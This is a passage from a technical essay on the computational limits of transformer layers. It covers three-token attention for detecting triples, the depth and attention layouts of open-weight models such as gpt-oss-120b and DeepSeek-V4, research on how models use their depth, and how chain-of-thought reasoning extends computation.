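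Approximation can be much faster than exact computation, taking nearly linear time for Strassen attention, but only if the entries of the queries and keys stay below roughly √(log N). For a million tokens, this limit is about 4. The Match3 constructions need entries that grow at least as fast as a power of N to separate a match from a near miss, so the fast approximation does not apply to them.

Tree attention drops one of Strassen attention's three dot products, leaving the score fᵢ·gⱼ + gⱼ·hₖ. The layer can sum over k for each j and then over j for each i, which takes only N² steps. The score links i to j and j to k, as function composition requires. With longer chains, one such layer can compose any fixed number of functions, while third-order and Strassen attention cannot compose even three. However, tree attention cannot use the Match3 solution by squares, which needs the dropped product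 of the first and third tokens.

### A new attention step or more layers

The table compares ways of computing Match3 exactly. It ignores constant factors, and it ignores the length of the vectors except in the row for wider layers. The rows for ordinary layers use the earlier constructions based on the Fourier transform and on sorting.

| Approach | Growth | 1,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
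| One third-order layer | N³ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁸ |
| One Strassen layer, 1969 algorithm | N^2.81 | 3 × 10⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| One Strassen layer, best known exponent | N^2.37 | 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ordinary small layers, M = 2N − 2 | N² log N | 3 × 10⁷ (26 layers) | 5 × 10¹³ (46 layers) |
| A few ordinary layers about √N wide, any M | N^2.5 | 3 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁵ |
| Ordinary layers, one written token per pair | N⁴ | 10¹² | 10²⁴ |

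In theory, adding layers takes less computation than any version of three-token attention that can be run today. Listing every pair in a chain of thought takes by far the most computation, but it requires no change to the network.

Extra layers and written tokens are also more general than third-order attention, which compares only three tokens at once. Each further token in the comparison multiplies the computation by N. The proof that log-precision Transformers stay within TC0 also applies to third-order attention, with a lookup table for every triple of tokens instead of every pair and sums of N² terms instead of N. A fixed number of third-order layers can therefore still solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. But a long enough chain of thought can solve problems outside TC0, unless TC0 is larger than theorists believe.

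The better argument for changing attention is that it may make triple detection easier to learn. To reach the 26-layer solution, training would have to discover something like a Fourier transform, and nobody has shown that it does. One third-order head needs only five numbers per vector, and small networks with three-token attention learn such tasks more easily. This advantage matters most where triples are central to the problem, as in protein structure. In language models, three-token attention reduced loss by a percent or two in a handful of runs that matched training data but not computation. The obvious comparison would be with an ordinary model that has a few more layers and the same computing budget.

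## The depth of real language models set against the bounds

Whether extra layers are a good substitute for a new attention step depends partly on how many layers real models have. The companies behind the leading closed models do not publish their numbers of layers and heads, so the table compares four open-weight models, whose numbers are public, with the largest GPT-3 model.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Head dimension m | Bits per weight | Context in tokens |
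|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 96 | 96 | 128 | 16 | 2,048 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 36 | 64 | 64 | about 4 | 131,072 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 43 | 64 | 512 | about 4 | 1 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 61 | 128 | 512 | about 4 | 1 million |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 93 | 96 | 128 | about 4 | 1 million |

The newer figures come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the model card for *Kimi K3*. Kimi K3's head dimension is from its configuration file, as listed in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. All four newer models are mixtures of experts. Each feed-forward step has many small networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. The low precision applies mainly to the experts, which hold most of the weights.

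None of the newer models is as deep as GPT-3, although Kimi K3 has 16 times as many parameters and almost 500 times the context. Depth also varies a lot between models of similar size. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, has 88 layers according to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), while gpt-oss-120b, with 117 billion, has 36. Engineering constraints are one reason. *GLM-5* (2026) explains that the model's developers doubled its size to 744 billion parameters but cut the number of layers to 80 to reduce the traffic between processors that hold different experts.

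### The triple bound with real numbers

A single attention layer that solves Match3 needs mpH of at least c·N/log log N, for some unspecified constant c. The next table omits c. It uses p = 16 for every model because only the precision of the numbers inside attention matters, as the bound allows the feed-forward steps to be any function. With 8-bit numbers in attention, mpH would be half as large.

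| Model | mpH of one layer | N/log log N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 196,608 | 592 | 332 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 65,536 | 32,000 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 524,288 | 232,000 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,048,576 | 232,000 | 4.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 196,608 | 232,000 | 0.85 |

The bound does not rule out that a single layer of GPT-3's size could detect triples. With M = 2N − 2, a full context of 2,048 integers takes up 24,576 bits, at 12 bits per integer, and the heads of one layer can pass on eight times that many. One token could in principle collect the whole list and search it for a triple in the feed-forward step.

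Kimi K3 has the same number of heads and the same dimension as GPT-3, so its mpH is identical. Its ratio is below 1, so a single layer of this size could not solve Match3 on a million tokens if c were 1.

Whether the communication proof rules out Match3 for a layer of Kimi K3's size depends on the constant in the bound. Alice and Bob exchange m + 2 numbers per head, or 12,480 numbers for such a layer. To solve set disjointness for a million tokens, they need at least 500,000 bits, or 40 bits per number. If 16 bits per number were always enough to get the right answer, a layer that solved Match3 would let them solve set disjointness with too few bits. That is impossible, so the layer could not solve Match3. But the proof allows on the order of p log log N bits per number to keep rounding errors harmless. That is about 69 bits here, which is more than 40, so there is no contradiction.

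Even a sharper constant would answer the question for only one layer. The Fourier construction for M = 2N − 2 takes 46 layers for a million tokens, fewer than DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3 has. But it needs every token to attend to every other, which the mask in these decoders prevents.

Pairs are easy to detect at these dimensions. The construction with angles would need more than 16 bits of precision, since for M = 131,072 it has to detect a difference in about the 30th binary place. With longer vectors, a head can avoid this by comparing the integers digit by digit. Each integer becomes 17 binary digits, with −1 in place of 0. Token i's query holds the digits of xᵢ, and token j's key holds those of −xⱼ modulo M. Their dot product is 17 for a match and at most 15 otherwise, and multiplying the scores by 7 is enough to separate the two cases among 131,072 tokens. This uses only 17 of the 64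 entries in each query and key vector of a gpt-oss head. These heads also have an equivalent of the blank token, a learned term that OpenAI added to softmax's denominator so that a head can ignore every token.

For regular languages, the construction with 4 log₂ N + 5 layers covers 128 tokens with 36 layers, 16,384 with 61 and about four million with 93. As before, these lengths are not upper limits, and they assume standard attention layers.

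### Layers that see only part of the context

A model's layer count overstates how often distant tokens can exchange information, because some layers attend only to nearby tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, every second layer attends only to a window of 128 tokens. The 18 windowed layers together can carry information across roughly 2,300 tokens, so anything further away depends on the other 18 layers. In the model described in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), only 13 of the 52 layers attend to the whole context.

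Kimi K3 has 24 full attention layers and 69 linear attention layers, which keep only a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens. Its one-trillion-parameter predecessor used softmax attention in every layer, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). The theorem on hybrid decoders is a reason to count the two kinds of layer separately, because even thousands of linear layers cannot replace a missing full attention layer on the task with L dependent lookups.

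DeepSeek-V4-Pro compresses the context instead. One type of layer merges every four tokens into one entry and lets each token attend to 1,024 of the resulting 250,000 entries. The other type merges every 128 tokens and lets each token attend to all of the roughly 7,800 resulting entries. Both also attend to the latest 128 tokens individually. The one-layer bound is proved for ordinary softmax attention, so it does not directly cover a layer that first selects which entries to use.

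The choice of which layers keep full attention matters a great deal. The GLM-5 team restricted half the layers of a 40-layer, nine-billion-parameter model to attention windows of 4,096 tokens. They then tested it at a length of 128,000 tokens on RULER, a benchmark for finding and combining information in long texts.

| Layers with full attention | Score without further training | Score after further training |
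|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 75.3 | |
| Every second layer | 6.5 | 44.9 |
| 20 layers chosen by a search | 54.0 | 69.6 |

Long-range retrieval in this model therefore depends heavily on particular layers, and retraining only partly moved that work elsewhere.

### Why the exponential layer count sets no minimum for language

GPT-3's context contains 2,048 × 12,288 numbers, about 25 million. If each were rounded to one decimal place, the lookup table of Yun and colleagues would need a layer count about 25 million digits long, while GPT-3 has 96 layers. The exponential count comes from one construction, which could use width instead of depth and which allows for functions whose values on neighbouring cubes are unrelated.

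Language must be far from an arbitrary function of its context, or no existing model could predict it. The files of gpt-oss-120b take up 60.8 GiB, or about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. Its vocabulary of 201,088 tokens can form about 4 × 10¹⁰ ordered pairs, and a table with an arbitrary next token for each pair would take about 7 × 10¹¹ bits. The model is therefore too small to store an arbitrary rule for contexts of just two tokens, yet it handles contexts of up to 131,072 tokens.

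Training data would run out almost as quickly. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. A vocabulary of 201,088 tokens allows 8 × 10¹⁵ contexts of three tokens, so at least 99.5% of them would never occur in a dataset of that size.

None of this proves that language needs little depth. Some texts state the result of a long calculation without showing the steps, and predicting that result exactly in one pass can be as hard as doing the calculation. Nobody has defined the function that language models approximate precisely enough to derive a minimum depth, so evidence about how much depth is useful has to come from experiments.

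### Depth at a fixed number of parameters

Adding layers normally adds parameters too, so a comparison between deep and shallow models may only show the effect of size. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) offset the added parameters by making the feed-forward steps narrower, and kept the attention heads and token vectors the same. They trained decoders of three sizes on about 131 billion tokens of web text and compared their perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for better models.

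| Parameters | Best depth | Perplexity with one layer, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 5 | 1.59 |
| 134 million | 12 | 1.86 |
| 374 million | 24 | 1.99 |

Larger models benefited from more layers, but the returns diminished quickly at every size. Going from one layer to two improved performance greatly, while going from two to four helped much less.

Petty and colleagues made room for extra layers by narrowing the feed-forward steps, and perplexity started to rise once these were narrower than the token vectors. The best depth is therefore the point where narrowing begins to do more harm than extra depth does good, and it might change with a different way of making room. Their models also had at most 374 million parameters, far fewer than current models have.

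Petty and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on four tasks that combine familiar elements in new ways. Deeper models generalised better, even when compared at checkpoints with equal perplexity. On three of the tasks, nearly all the benefit came from the first two to six layers. In two of these tasks, which involve translating sentences into logical formulas, depth helped with familiar words in new roles, but even the deepest models failed on new structures, such as relative clauses nested more deeply than in training. The constructions with repeated halving suggest that depth should be especially useful for nesting, so the models probably failed because training did not produce such a solution.

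The time a pass takes grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, because each layer needs the output of the one before. Petty and colleagues therefore recommend shallower models than usual for a given number of parameters.

### What the later layers do

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. Relative to this sum, the outputs were much smaller in the second half of the network than in the first, except in the last few layers.

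They then skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers computed, but it changed the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. They also read out a provisional prediction after every layer. From around the middle of the network, these predictions converged on the final one, which suggests that the second half mostly refines the next-token probabilities.

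Skipping a late layer only for the earlier tokens of a text hardly changed the computation for later tokens. This is partly because of how a decoder is designed. In an 80-layer decoder, later tokens can use a result from layer 70 only in layers 71 to 80, so results from late layers have little chance to be useful to them.

That does not explain why harder problems used no more depth than easy ones. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average position of the layers, weighted by their influence. This average stayed about the same for questions that chain more facts together and for harder mathematics problems. In arithmetic with several steps, the later steps did not move to later layers, which they would have to do if they built on earlier results.

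Finally, they fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper Qwen 2.5 14B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model seems to spread a similar computation over more layers. This is weaker evidence than the skipping experiments, because a linear map can fit most of a vector well and still miss a small but important part.

Most of these measurements used ten mathematics problems, and the comparison of difficulty levels used twenty per level. Depth still has some use. Among 132 open models, deeper ones scored higher on a set of benchmarks, even after controlling for other measures of scale.

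The cause may be the training task rather than the architecture. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on mathematics, and these did use more layers for later steps. Merrill and Sabharwal trained networks to track five objects, and those with five more layers could handle sequences about twice as long. Training can evidently produce deep computations when the task consistently requires them, but predicting ordinary text may rarely require them.

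### Connecting and repeating layers

Kimi K3 and both DeepSeek-V4 models also changed how layers pass on their results. Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals, which Kimi designed to improve the flow of information across layers. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the model's 93 layers are grouped into eight blocks. Each attention or feed-forward step takes a weighted mix of at most nine sources: the original embedding, a summary of each finished block, and the running sum within the current block. An early result can then reach a late layer without passing through a single sum shared by all layers. SemiAnalysis cites the developer's figures of about 25% higher training efficiency for less than 2% extra cost.

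DeepSeek-V4 keeps four running sums for each token instead of one. Every layer takes its input from a mixture of the four and adds its output to all of them. Between layers, a 4 × 4 matrix mixes the sums. Its entries are never negative, and each row and column adds up to one, which prevents the mixing from amplifying signals over 61 layers. Keeping four sums raises the capacity of V4-Pro's residual stream from 7,168 numbers per token to 28,672. Csordás and colleagues had suggested that this capacity might be a bottleneck, since the later layers work largely independently and the stream must hold all the information they need at once.

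Neither change adds sequential steps, because a pass still goes through 93 layers. Higher training efficiency also doesn't show that the later layers compute anything new.

Looped models do add steps without adding parameters, because they run the same layers several times. One of the two constructions for regular languages already works this way, repeating the same eight-layer block for every round of halving. The one with 4 log₂ N + 5 layers needs only four layers per round, but it does not reuse them. Csordás and colleagues compared an ordinary Transformer with MoEUT, a looped mixture of experts, after training both on mathematics problems. In the few examples they inspected, the looped model used more of its depth, and the amount seemed to depend on the input. On a test with longer multiplication and division problems, the models scored as follows:

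| What the model learned to predict | Ordinary Transformer | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | 41% | 36% |
| Answers only | 48% | 63% |

On this test, looping helped only when the models did not have to predict the questions. A question is mostly unpredictable, and Csordás and colleagues suspect that modelling its many possible continuations takes up layers that could otherwise be used to compute the answer. Some proposals would let models "think" by looping internally instead of writing tokens. If the usual training objective stops models from using more depth on harder problems, a looped architecture alone will not help.

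### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Vector length and precision also limit how many different texts a model can produce, and adding layers does not relax this limit. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (listed by ICML as *The Expressivity Limits of Transformers*), Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) call a sequence accessible if a model that always picks the most likely token produces it in response to some prompt. The prompt can consist of any k vectors, including ones that match no real token.

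The proof counts prompts. If each vector has d entries and the model can distinguish B values of each entry, there are at most B^(dk) different prompts, and so at most that many outputs. A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ sequences of length n. Some sequences are therefore inaccessible as soon as

n > k · d · ln B / ln V

and beyond this point, the accessible share shrinks by a factor of V with every further token. For d = 1,000, B = 1,000 and V = 100,000, the limit is 600 tokens per prompt vector.

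To test the bound, Meyer and colleagues froze trained models and searched for vectors that made them output a given text exactly. With one to five vectors, the search nearly always succeeded up to a certain text length and then failed abruptly. This length grew in proportion to the number of vectors. In seven models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the simplest form of the bound allowed 8 to 20 times as many tokens as the search achieved. Accounting for which vectors the models actually use, and how much space each next token occupies among them, reduced the gap to a factor of 4.6 to 10.8. Part of the remaining gap may arise because the search can miss vectors that would work.

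The result is useful for anyone who wants to compress a long text into a few vectors. For ordinary prompts, a simpler limit applies to every deterministic program. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are only V^k possible prompts of k tokens, so they can produce at most V^k different outputs, which excludes nearly all strings longer than the prompt.

Meyer and colleagues also prove that the number of accessible sequences is finite even if prompts can have any length. The proof assumes that the model cannot distinguish prompts whose tokens have sufficiently similar distributions, an assumption they call non-trivial. They connect the theorem with their experiment on models trained to copy strings of up to 50 tokens. The models copied somewhat longer strings almost perfectly, then failed abruptly beyond a certain length. But with the numbers in the example above, the theorem only excludes sequences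 longer than 10³⁰⁰⁰ tokens, so it cannot explain failures within a normal context window. Poor generalisation from short training strings is a more likely cause.

### Many passes instead of one

The limits on a single pass apply to each token a model writes, but not to the combined computation over thousands of tokens. OpenAI's smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers and writes more than 20,000 tokens on average for a problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Each pass can build on the tokens before it, so the computation over 20,000 tokens can be up to 480,000 layers deep.

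*Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Li and colleagues that a network of constant depth and precision can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing T tokens. In practice, a chain of thought can also make up for composition that the layers do not perform. Csordás and colleagues point out that the model turns an intermediate result into text and starts the next step from that text.

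OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b at three settings for how long it reasons. The network has the same 36 layers at each setting.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, without tools | 56.3% | 80.4% | 95.8% |
| AIME 2025, without tools | 50.4% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 72.9% | 91.6% | 97.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.9% | 88.0% | 90.0% |

Longer reasoning helped far more on competition mathematics than on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. The scores do not measure how much of the gain comes from extra sequential steps, because a longer chain of thought also lets the model check its work and try again.

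Tools extend the computation further. If a model writes a Python program with a loop, an ordinary computer can run the loop a million times, and the model only has to read the result. DeepSeek-V4 keeps all its earlier reasoning in the context during conversations that use tools, so later steps can build on it.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of discrete reasoning with low scores on two hard mathematics benchmarks, 23% for Gemini 3 Pro on one and 29% for GPT-5.2 Pro on the other. Both models, which newer ones have since replaced, write long chains of thought, so limits on a single forward pass cannot explain these scores.

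One small attention layer cannot detect every triple in a long list, but in 2026 Claude, a Transformer that can write out its reasoning, discovered a 3SUM algorithm that searches for a triple faster than the algorithms people had found. This discovery is a better guide than the one-layer limit to what such systems can do.
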